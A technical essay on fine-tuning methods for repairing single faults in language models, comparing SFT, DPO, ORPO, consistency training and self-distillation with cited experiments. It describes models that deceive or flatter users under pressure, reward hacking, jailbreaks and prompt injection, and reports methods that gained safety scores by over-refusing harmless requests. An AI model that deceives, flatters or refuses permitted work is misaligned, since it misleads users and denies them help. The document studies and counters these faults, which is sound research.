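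In practice, DPO also slows down, because the weight it gives each preference pair shrinks as the margin grows. But filtered SFT slows down even if nothing else goes wrong, and each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes about ten times as long as the one before.

Sampling noise makes this worse. If the model fails once in a thousand answers, filtering a thousand samples removes about one of them. The other 999 are ordinary samples, and training on those has no effect on average, so almost everything the model learns from this set is noise.

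Developers should therefore collect prompts on which the model often fails, though a model that fails nine times in ten needs about ten samples for each usable answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected methods from AI agents and human researchers for training models to avoid ten faults. For a model that states falsehoods under pressure, one human researcher proposed sampling two or three answers to each prompt, keeping mainly the prompts on which the model gave in, and discarding the answers in which it did. The researcher chose SFT over DPO because of the falling refusal rates that Razin and colleagues had reported.

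The result also depends on what the filter checks. If a judge misses a tenth of the failures, the optimum in the example above has a failure rate of 1.1% instead of zero. If the judge also favours long answers, the model learns to write longer ones.

A general quality score is a poor substitute for a filter on the fault itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used an external reward model to pick the best of several answers from models they had deliberately made sycophantic, then ran SFT on the selected answers. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs and rose by 1.5 percentage points on average. It hardly changed when they trained on one answer per prompt without selection, falling by an average of 0.7 points.

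Those unselected answers came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Developers who want the optimum derived above should instead sample with the model's normal randomness. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per prompt, so SFT on it makes that answer more likely and the model's other good answers less likely.

### Moving the contrast into the prompts

Filtering the answers doesn't prevent over-correction. As with preference pairs, the model may learn to disagree with everyone if every user in the data is wrong.

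Africa and Mani produced their sycophantic models by training on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The resulting models also confirmed wrong answers, 77.6% of the time on average, excluding runs in which the fault did not appear. A repair set in which every user is wrong could similarly teach a model to reject correct answers.

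Matched prompts prevent this by including both cases in nearly the same words:

| Prompt | Target |
|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Sydney, right? | No, it's Canberra. |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra, right? | Yes, it's Canberra. |

A model that treats the two prompts alike can at best give "No" and "Yes" a probability of one half each, which leaves a loss of 0.69 at the first token. To lower the loss further, it has to respond to the difference between the prompts.

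This brings back part of what a preference pair provides. Write the model's internal vectors for the two prompts as $s + d$ and $s - d$, where $s$ is what they share and $d$ is what separates them. Suppose the model starts with the same token probabilities $p$ on both. One SFT step on both examples then changes the last layer's weights by

$$\Delta W = \eta \left[ (e_{\text{No}} + e_{\text{Yes}} - 2p)\, s^\top + (e_{\text{No}} - e_{\text{Yes}})\, d^\top \right]$$

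The term with $d$ is the direction of a preference pair. It raises "No" and lowers "Yes" to the extent that the prompt looks like one with a false claim, and does the reverse for a true claim. It does not affect other tokens. The term with $s$ is ordinary SFT pressure, which makes other acceptable openings such as "Actually" less likely on both prompts. Using the model's own filtered answers as targets reduces this pressure.

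The method also needs $d$ to reflect whether the claim is true. Pandey found such a signal with probes, even in small models that agreed with false claims.

### A recipe against deception

The best method the AI agents found against deception is SFT on matched prompts. Deception here means that the model states something it knows to be false because of pressure in the prompt. For example, Gemma-2-2B-it, the model Chen and colleagues used, might name Canberra as Australia's capital when asked directly, but switch to Sydney when a user offers a tip for a pleasing answer or when a document in the prompt already contains the mistake.

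The dataset has 2,000 to 2,600 examples in six families, and the model being trained supplies the answers:

| Family | Prompt | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured question | A factual question with pressure to answer differently | The model's answer to the plain question |
| Pressured completion | A statement to complete, with the same kind of pressure and sometimes a harmless formatting instruction | The plain answer, reformatted by a program if the prompt asks for it |
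| Neutral question | The plain question | The model's answer to it |
| Planted premise | A true or false statement that the model should continue truthfully | For a true one, the model's answer. For a false one, a correction of three to five words and then the model's answer |
| Format guard | A question with a formatting instruction in front | The model's answer, if a program confirms that it follows the instruction |
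| General instructions | Unrelated requests | The model's usual answer |

The planted premises are the part of the data with matched true and false examples. A program takes 50 simple facts about capitals, chemical elements, currencies, languages and continents, and makes false versions by shifting the answers along each list. It then puts the true and false statements in identical wording. Training on the false statements alone could teach the model to contradict any text it has to continue. Including the true ones penalizes that behavior.

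A model that learns to ignore pressure might learn to ignore any added text, including a legitimate request to answer in capitals or in three bullet points. To prevent this, the recipe gives extra weight to format guards, which are examples in which the model obeys such requests. It puts some of the requests in the same place as the pressure, so the model can't tell from position alone which text to ignore.

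Training covers only the answer tokens and changes only small matrices added to the attention layers. The agent left the other layers frozen on the theory that they store most of the model's factual knowledge.

The method closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, measured as a geometric mean over three deception tests. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the method was the best of many that the agents tried. It also improved the model's results on a deception benchmark that the agents never saw. In a separate audit, another model invented scenarios and a judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. In three-turn conversations, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 5.7. The repair carries over to new tests, but much less than you would expect from the 82% figure.

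The guards did not fully protect instruction-following. IFEval tests whether answers obey checkable instructions. On this test, the winning methods for five of the ten faults, including deception, scored 9.5 to 12 points lower than the original models. Each drop is within its margin of error because the test used only 200 prompts, but scores fell for all ten faults, so the overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

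The 82% is also the result of the whole recipe, so it doesn't show how much the matched premises contributed. The false premises are easy, too. Shifting a list of capitals gives Australia another country's capital, never Sydney, which is the mistake people actually make. A developer could do better by asking the model for its most likely wrong answers and using those as the false premises.

Of the agents' 1,601 proposals, 56% included filtering generated examples, and 55% included matched examples that differed only in the variable of interest. These percentages are better evidence of what the literature recommends than of what works.

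### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Consistency training gets its targets from a different prompt. The model answers a clean prompt, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", and its answer becomes the SFT target for the same question wrapped in pressure, such as "I'm sure it's Sydney, but what is the capital of Australia?" With enough samples, the optimum is

$$\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

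If the model gives in to the pressure every time, filtering leaves nothing to train on, but the clean prompt still yields a good target on the first attempt. However, the resulting distribution is no longer the failure-free one closest to the original model's. The model learns to answer as if the user had made no claim, so it may state that the capital is Canberra without acknowledging the user's mistake.

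Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared four ways of using such prompts:

- **Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)** is the SFT method just described.
- **Activation consistency training (ACT)** uses no target text. It trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean one, over the final tokens that the two prompts share.
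- **DPO** uses the wrapped prompt, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the chosen answer and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one.
- **SFT on stale targets** uses good answers from an older model.

Before training a model with ACT, the researchers tested whether the idea could work by copying the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

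For the sycophancy experiment they used multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong option. The table gives the share of test questions on which the model did not pick that option:

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | DPO | Stale SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% | 73.0% |
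| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% | 81.4% |

BCT helped every model and changed accuracy by less than two points on the same questions without the user's opinion. Stale targets from GPT-3.5-Turbo cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. This strongly supports using self-generated targets when the alternative is targets from a much weaker model.

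DPO did best on the model that failed most often and made the one that failed least considerably worse. The choice of pairs may explain this. In their jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused when clean and answered when wrapped in a jailbreak, so every pair contained one success and one failure. If the sycophancy pairs had no such filter, most of those for Gemini 2.5 Flash would contain two correct answers, and pairs of that kind lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiment. The results would then be stronger evidence against using unfiltered pairs than against DPO.

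The sycophancy test also has a gap, because its users are always wrong. The accuracy test includes no user opinion, so a model that avoided whatever option the user named would do well on both. The results don't show whether the trained models still agree with users who are right, or accept corrections to their own mistakes.

The jailbreak experiment does test neighbouring behaviour. Here the wrapper is a role-play or some other trick that gets the model to answer a harmful request. The filter left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two middle columns show how often attacks succeeded on two test sets, and the last two show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful:

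| Training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Stale SFT | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT and DPO stopped nearly all the ClearHarm attacks, but both made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Which method did this more depends on the test set, and the differences between methods are uncertain because the two sets contain only 86 and 105 harmless requests. BCT looked better on Gemma 3 27B, which still answered 89.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests after BCT, compared with 76.2% after DPO and 69.9% after stale SFT. However, more ClearHarm attacks succeeded after BCT (11.0%, compared with 5.6% after DPO and 6.1% after stale SFT).

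Part of the over-refusal comes from how Irpan and colleagues picked the final models, since some other BCT settings lost less helpfulness but gained less safety. But the training data also had only refusals as targets, so a model could fit them perfectly by refusing anything that looked like a trick. Irpan and colleagues left out examples with the same role-play around a harmless request and a helpful answer as the target. They did this to compare the methods on their own, and they expect that adding such examples would reduce over-refusal.

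ACT had milder side effects. Three of the four Gemma models answered harmless WildJailbreak requests at least as often after ACT as before. But ACT stopped far fewer attacks than BCT on the three newest models, so it was not better overall.

### When the clean answer is already faulty

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat whatever it does on the clean prompt, so it can spread a fault as easily as remove one. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge this and trained only on prompts where the clean behaviour was good.

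Africa and Mani tested BCT and ACT on models built to be faulty. In the sycophantic models, BCT raised the sycophancy rate by 10.0 points on average and ACT raised it by 18.8. The same methods lowered reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored, by about 50 points. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Ordinary chat models usually answer clean prompts well, but the faulty models often showed the fault even on clean prompts.

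The principle is sound, but these results are weak evidence for it. In the paper's one sycophancy example, the clean prompt asks for a greatest common divisor and includes no opinion from the user, so it is hard to see how the answer could be sycophantic. The training also seems to have broken the models, and we can learn little about sycophancy from a model that can barely answer questions. After BCT and ACT, the models averaged 25.7% and 28.2% on MMLU, a four-option test where guessing gives 25%. The paper's breakdowns of this score by method and by model contradict each other, so the true loss of ability is unclear.

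Five other methods, which all run SFT on the model's own selected or revised answers, preserved more ability, according to the breakdown by method. Under these methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in a Llama model without chat training but was almost unchanged (−0.2 points) in the chat version of the same model. Repairing a chat model that answers "Canberra" when nobody pushes it is much closer to the second case. The sensible precaution is to run the failure check on the clean answers too and drop every prompt whose clean answer fails.

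### Training only where the answers part

In the earlier forty-token example, most of SFT's push fell on words unrelated to the failure. Developers can remove that part of the push with a mask:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 where the good answer differs from a failed answer aligned with it, and 0 elsewhere. If the good answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the failed one differs only in the city, only "Canberra" counts toward the loss. The model still reads the other words but isn't directly trained to produce them, so training puts no direct pressure on phrasing, length or the end-of-answer token.

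The closest experimental support for masked SFT comes from Lai and colleagues, who found that a masked version of DPO reduced sycophancy about as much as ordinary DPO. Unlike DPO, masked SFT does not train against the rejected tokens, so it may need more training for the same effect.

The mask helps more when people or another model wrote the targets. Most of the gradient on shared tokens then trains the model to imitate the writer's style, and the mask removes that gradient. When the targets are samples from the model itself, the gradient on shared tokens largely averages out even without the mask.

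As with preference pairs, masking works best when the good and failed answers share an opening. Developers can ensure this by cutting a failed answer just before the mistake and having the model continue from the right word. They should also check the learning rate, because if the training code averages the loss over the unmasked tokens, masking 39 of 40 tokens makes the step on the remaining token forty times as large.

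At the decisive token, the loss is still the ordinary SFT loss, so it does little against rare failures and also lowers the probability of good alternatives such as "not".

### What the data cannot express

These constructions help with different tests of isolation, and developers can combine them:

| Construction | Trained failure | New forms | Neighbouring good behaviour | Unrelated behaviour |
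|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered own answers | Falls slowly once it is rare | Depends on how varied the prompts are | Unprotected if every user is wrong | Well protected |
| Matched prompts | Falls | Better, since the model must use the deciding feature | Protected where the data cover it | Depends on who wrote the targets |
| Consistency training | Falls even if the model always fails under pressure | Depends on how varied the wrappers are | At risk, since the model learns to ignore the wrapper | Well protected if the targets are fresh |
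| Decisive tokens only | Falls, unless it is already rare | No extra help | No extra help | Phrasing and length protected |

None of them provides an example that marks the failure as wrong. The SFT loss treats a failing answer like any other answer missing from the data. Suppose the failure and an unusual but good answer each have a probability of 0.0005 for some prompt. In 1,000 filtered samples for that prompt, the good answer is missing 61% of the time, and the failure is always missing. When both are missing, the loss lowers their probabilities equally, and nothing in the data indicates that only one of them is a fault.

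Matched prompts partly solve this problem. "Yes, you're right" is the correct target for a user who is right, and the contrast between the prompts makes the model less likely to say it to a user who is wrong. But this works only for failures that would be good answers to some other prompt. Repeating a sentence endlessly is wrong for almost any prompt, so it has no natural matched prompt.

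## Adding a penalty or an anchor to supervised training

Unlike SFT, DPO trains against a failing answer and measures change against a frozen reference model. Developers can add either feature to SFT on its own, as a penalty on the failure or a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself.

### Penalizing the failing token

Endless repetition, the fault that matched prompts can't address, led to an early penalty of this kind. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, studied models that fell into loops when they always picked the most likely next token. In such text from their own model, 43% of short token sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing. They blamed the standard next-token loss and added an "unlikelihood" term to it. For one target token $c$ and one unwanted token $r$, the loss is

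$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_c - \alpha \log(1 - p_r)$$

The new term is zero when the unwanted token's probability $p_r$ is zero, and it grows without limit as $p_r$ approaches 1. The factor $\alpha$ sets the term's strength.

A simple rule picks the unwanted tokens, so nobody has to label them. In the first version, every token that has already appeared in the text is unwanted unless it is the correct next token. This is crude, because 49% of the next tokens in human text had also appeared in the previous 128 words. In the second version, the model writes a continuation and the loss penalizes only the tokens that belong to repeated sequences. Fewer than 1,500 updates of this kind substantially reduced the repetition, and Welleck and colleagues report that the model still predicted ordinary text about as well as before. The training repaired a single fault, though in a small model that only continued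 text.

For the Sydney failure, $c$ is "Canberra" and $r$ is "Sydney". One step lowers the logit of "Sydney" by $\eta(1+\alpha)\,p_r$, whereas plain SFT lowers it by $\eta\,p_r$. In the worked example with starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, a unit step with $\alpha = 1$ reduces the probability of "Sydney" to 0.077, compared with 0.088 for SFT and 0.025 for the pair step.

The penalty hardly helps when the failure is rare. If "Sydney" starts at a probability of 0.001, the penalty doubles the push on its logit from 0.001 to 0.002, but its probability still rises slightly, as it does under SFT. The loss depends on the failure's absolute probability, so a fault that appears once in a thousand answers adds almost nothing to it.

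The naive loss that made Rafailov and colleagues' models degenerate is also called "unlikelihood", but it differs from the term used by Welleck and colleagues. It lowers $\log p_r$ itself, which has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss further by making the rejected answer even rarer. Welleck and colleagues' term has less effect as the probability it penalizes falls, which makes it safer but also weaker against rare failures.

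### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combined SFT with a penalty on a whole rejected answer. Their method, odds ratio preference optimization, needs preference pairs but no reference model. It first averages the log-probability of an answer over its $T$ tokens and converts the result to odds:

$$P(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}$$

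The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left( \log \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_c)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_r)} \right)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second falls as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected one's. Hong and colleagues use odds rather than probabilities to keep the penalty mild. Raising $P$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the probability by only 1.1 but the odds by 11, so the model can lower the second term largely by making the chosen answer more likely, without making the rejected one much less likely.

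The gradient of the second term has a weight that plays the same role as DPO's $\sigma(-\beta m)$:

$$\delta = \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_r)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_c) + \mathrm{odds}(y_r)}$$

This weight depends on how likely the two answers are now, not on how much their likelihoods have changed since training began. It stays above one half while the failure is the more likely answer, so ORPO avoids the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues found in DPO. But if the failure is already rare when training begins, the weight starts small.

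The table compares how hard each loss pushes down the failing token's logit in the first step. The chosen token has a probability of 0.3, and the step size is 1:

| Loss | Failure at 0.1 | Failure at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| SFT with unlikelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| ORPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The push shrinks about a hundredfold in the first three rows but not at all for DPO. This difference is important, whereas the absolute sizes matter little because developers choose a different learning rate for each method.

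ORPO does better than this on longer answers because it averages over tokens. Suppose the model gives every token in two seven-token answers a probability of 0.9, except for the decisive word. If the right word has a probability of 0.3 and the wrong one 0.1, the weight is 0.37. If the wrong word's probability is 0.001 instead, the averaged probabilities are 0.77 and 0.34, and the weight is 0.13. The weight drops by a factor of about three, compared with almost ninety for a one-token answer.

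ORPO's larger drawback for isolating the correction is that the gradients on wording shared by both answers, such as a common opening, don't cancel. The SFT term trains every token of the chosen answer. The second term also multiplies each answer's gradient by an extra factor of $1/(1-P)$, which in this example is 4.3 for the chosen answer and 1.5 for the rejected one. The model therefore learns the chosen answer's phrasing along with the correction.

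Hong and colleagues also ran a test whose results support adding some kind of penalty. They trained a 350-million-parameter model with SFT on only the chosen answers from a public set of dialogues, and the rejected answers became more likely too, sometimes more likely than the chosen ones. In code models, by contrast, Yin and colleagues found that SFT made the other answers less likely. One explanation is that a model new to dialogue first learns what dialogue looks like, which makes good and bad replies alike more likely. With ORPO at $\lambda = 1$, the rejected answers became less likely, and the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as under SFT.

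Most of the ORPO paper's other results concern general quality. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr-Beta, which was trained with SFT and then DPO. The larger models used $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25, so the penalty was weaker than in the table. The ORPO models also gave more similar answers than the DPO models when asked the same question five times, which suggests that probability had concentrated on fewer good answers.

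### Tying the model to its frozen copy

In DPO, the reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they affect the weight of each update but not its direction. HyPO, a variant that Raheja and Pochhi describe, adds an explicit KL penalty to limit changes outside the preference pair as well. It computes this penalty on fresh answers from the model being trained.

SFT can have such a penalty too. At each position in a text, the frozen copy gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the loss penalizes the trained model for departing from them:

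$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta \right)$$

It matters a great deal which prompts the KL term covers. If it covers the same prompt as the SFT example, the two pushes on the logits are $e_c - p$ and $\lambda(p_{\text{ref}} - p)$, and they balance at

$$p = \frac{e_c + \lambda\, p_{\text{ref}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the worked example settles at 0.65 for "Canberra", 0.30 for "not" and 0.05 for "Sydney". The ratio of "Sydney" to "not", the other acceptable answer, stays at its original value, which is better than the result of the first SFT step. But "Sydney" cannot fall below half its original probability, because the KL term keeps the model close to a frozen copy that has the same fault. Developers should therefore apply the KL term to prompts on which the model already behaves well, such as unrelated requests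 and prompts in which the user correctly says "Canberra".

A simpler anchor is replay, which mixes ordinary examples into the training data. If the frozen model wrote the answers, the average loss on them equals a constant plus the same KL divergence, so replay is a noisier version of the KL term. If people or another model wrote them, replay trains the model to imitate those writers instead.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared the two as ways to prevent a related problem, in which training a model on narrowly harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. A KL term reduced this misbehaviour by about 95%, but it also kept the model from learning tasks that require behaviour very different from the original model's. The paper concludes that mixing carefully selected safety data into the training data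 works best.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that the choice of replay data made a difference. Mixing in the model's reports about itself prevented the spread better than mixing in ordinary instruction data, at shares from 1% to 33% of the training mix. Neither paper removed an existing fault, and the second comparison covers one model and one dataset. Still, they suggest that replay should include the behaviour most at risk. For the Sydney failure, that means including examples of agreeing with correct users and accepting valid corrections, as well as recipes and code.

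### Learning from a whole distribution

Self-distillation uses the frozen copy of the model to correct the failure, whereas the KL term above uses it to limit how much the model changes. The frozen copy acts as a teacher under conditions in which it doesn't fail, and the model in training learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, not just one correct answer.

Chen and colleagues, whose study of AI agents supplied the deception recipe in the previous section, reproduce a version of this that one agent found in the literature. The teacher sees a clean prompt and the student sees the same question with pressure added. The student writes an answer $y$, and at each of its tokens the loss compares the two distributions:

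$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})} \left[ \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big( \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}, y_{<t}) \Big) \right]$$

Some pairs in the data use the clean prompt on both sides as an anchor. The goal is the same as in Irpan and colleagues' consistency training, but the student gets much more information from each token because the teacher's distribution covers failures and good answers that a single sample would miss.

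Suppose an ideal teacher, on the same pressured prompt, assigns 0.01 to "Sydney", 0.33 to "Canberra" and 0.66 to "not". For the simpler KL direction used in the anchor, the step on the logits is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, or −0.09, +0.03 and +0.06. One unit step compares with SFT as follows:

| | "Sydney" | "Canberra" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
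| After the SFT step | 0.088 | 0.590 | 0.322 |
| After the distillation step | 0.088 | 0.298 | 0.614 |

Both steps reduce the failure equally, but distillation leaves the good answers almost unchanged. It needs no rejected answer, because the teacher's low probability for "Sydney" already marks that token as the one to avoid. However, distillation requires finding such a teacher, and the training pressure against the failure still shrinks as the student becomes less likely to produce it.

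### A search through 1,601 methods

The study by Chen and colleagues is the largest search so far for training methods against single faults. It covers ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and power seeking, each in an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy would read a survey of the literature and the other copies' results, write up a method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive a score.

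The agents could use almost any method, but they could not train on benchmark data or on text from a stronger model. As in the deception result, the score is the share of the gap closed, here measured over three to five benchmarks. A method scores zero unless it improves all of them. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

On all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Scoring methods on several benchmarks seems to have been important for this. One team working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, was scored on a single benchmark, and its best method closed 71% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method widened the gap by 12% and closed it by 2%, respectively.

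### What made the difference for sycophancy

Chen and colleagues then restricted what the agents could use to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The overall score combines three benchmarks, and the last two columns show the best method's result on two of them. The feedback benchmark tests whether the model's comments on a text follow the user's opinion of it. ELEPHANT uses posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict.

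| What the agents could use | Best overall score | Feedback | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data, unaltered | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on any data they could build | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT plus a KL term, any data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Anything | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

Letting the agents build their own data made no visible difference, but adding a KL term roughly quadrupled the score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the data.

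No run tested preference training on its own, so these results don't show that it works better than SFT. The third run banned it. The fourth allowed it, but the best method in that run was self-distillation from a teacher that the agent had improved by steering (shifting the model's internal activations away from the direction associated with sycophancy). Steering appeared in 74% of the methods in the fourth run, so it probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

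The third run doesn't isolate the anchor's effect either. The rules let agents use the KL term to hold the model near its original behaviour or to distil better answers into it, and 127 of the 151 methods that passed the capability check used it. Chen and colleagues credit self-distillation with most of the gain. If they are right, the improvement came mainly from a better training target, which SFT could in principle approach by sampling many answers from the same teacher, though half an hour of training may be too short for that.

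Each row is also a single run. In another experiment on the same fault and model, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' working environment. This changed the best score by six to nine points, but they say repeated runs varied by more than that. The eight-point difference between the last two rows could therefore be noise. The 14-point difference between the second and third rows is more convincing, but repeating each run once would help a lot. The figures are also the best of at least 150 attempts, measured on the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. Nobody tested these restricted runs on the unseen benchmark.

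The remaining benchmark is the closest to the Sydney failure because it tests whether a user's stated belief changes the model's answer to a factual question. The table's overall scores imply that the best methods closed only about 2% to 4% of the gap on this benchmark with plain SFT, and only about 8% in the other two runs.

Another experiment in the same paper weakens the claim that data matters little. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but couldn't change the training method. The best result scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. A strong model may be able to learn things from good examples that a 2-billion-parameter model can't.

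### What the agents chose

Across all 1,601 proposals, SFT was the main training method in 56% and preference optimization in 28%. Self-distillation made up another 14%. Many methods added something to the main loss:

| Addition | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Anchor (a KL term or replay) | 63% |
| Activation steering | 24% |
| Unlikelihood term | 19% |

For most faults, the agents settled on one approach early and stayed with it, so these shares don't rank the methods by how well they work. Chen and colleagues attribute each choice to what dominates the literature on that fault. For example, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy distilled the model's own non-sycophantic answers into it, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

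The agents' switches between methods are more informative. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty (answering confidently without knowing the answer), they began with SFT and switched to preference optimization about halfway through, once it scored better. This is mild evidence in favour of preference pairs for those two faults, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the later methods also benefited from what the agents had learned by then.

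Instruction-following dropped on all ten faults, so the popularity of anchors also isn't evidence that they work fully. The capability check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so the agents had little reason to prevent smaller ones.

### Higher safety scores through refusal

A model can score well on a safety benchmark by refusing more often, whatever its training loss. Chen and colleagues measured how much this pays. In one experiment on jailbreaks, agents optimized a single benchmark at a time, and a check rejected methods that made the model turn down too many harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods had the better safety scores by far:

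| Benchmark | Gap closed by accepted methods | Gap closed by methods rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the check required at least 58%.

The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour together in GLM-4-32B, a much larger open model. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. The best method overall scored 48.0 but failed the over-refusal check. On the part of the audit that covers sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions, the method that failed closed 64.5% of the gap, compared with 16.7% for the one that passed.

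Its over-refusal rating averaged 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.05 for the accepted method. Most conversations in the audit get the lowest rating, so a low average can still include some flat refusals. For example, the model would average about 1.87 if it flatly refused a harmless request in about one conversation in ten and behaved perfectly in the rest. Of the 73 submissions that the checks rejected in that run, 69 failed on over-refusal.

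The check rates refusals only in the adversarial conversations that produce the safety scores, so a model that had become evasive about ordinary questions could still pass. For the Sydney failure, the equivalent check measures how often the model contradicts users who correctly name Canberra. Developers should run it on every candidate they compare, because selecting on sycophancy scores alone will tend to favor the models that disagree most.

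## What each method needs in data and computation

For the same number of prompts, DPO takes two to three times as much computation as SFT. This difference rarely determines which method to use for fixing one specific failure, because finding and labelling examples of the failure usually costs more than either training run.

### Operations per token

In the forward pass, a model with $N$ parameters computes the probability of one token using about $2N$ arithmetic operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to change each parameter, takes about $4N$ more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore estimates the computation for SFT as $6N$ times the number of tokens times the number of passes over the data.

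DPO runs both passes on two answers, and the frozen reference model adds a forward pass on each. If the chosen answer has $T_c$ tokens and the rejected one $T_r$, one pass over the pair costs

$$C_{\text{SFT}} = 6N\,T_c, \qquad C_{\text{DPO}} = (6N + 2N)(T_c + T_r)$$

When the two answers in a pair are equally long, DPO takes $16N$ operations per token of answer length, 2.7 times as many as SFT. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them. Each training pass then takes $12N$ operations, twice as many as SFT. Computing the log-probabilities takes a further $4N$ once, so the saving starts with the second pass. Over three passes, the total is $40N$ instead of $48N$.

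These counts leave out the prompt. DPO software usually processes the prompt once with each answer, so including it doesn't change the ratio when the answers are equally long.

The ratio can change a lot when the two answers differ in length. If the fault is endless repetition, and the good answer has 250 tokens while the failing one has 2,000, DPO needs 12 times as much computation as SFT. Developers can cut the loop off after a few repetitions, but they shouldn't put an end-of-answer token after the cut. DPO would lower the probability of that token along with the rest of the rejected answer, which would train the model not to stop.

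The variants from earlier sections fall between SFT and DPO, again for answers of equal length:

| Training | Operations per token of answer length |
|---|---|
| SFT on existing answers | $6N$ |
| SFT on answers the model first has to write | $8N$ |
| SFT with a KL term on the same text | $8N$ |
| SFT with a penalty on a rejected answer, or ORPO | $12N$ |
| Self-distillation on freshly written answers | $12N$ |
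| DPO with stored reference scores | $12N$, plus $4N$ once |
| DPO with a live reference model | $16N$ |

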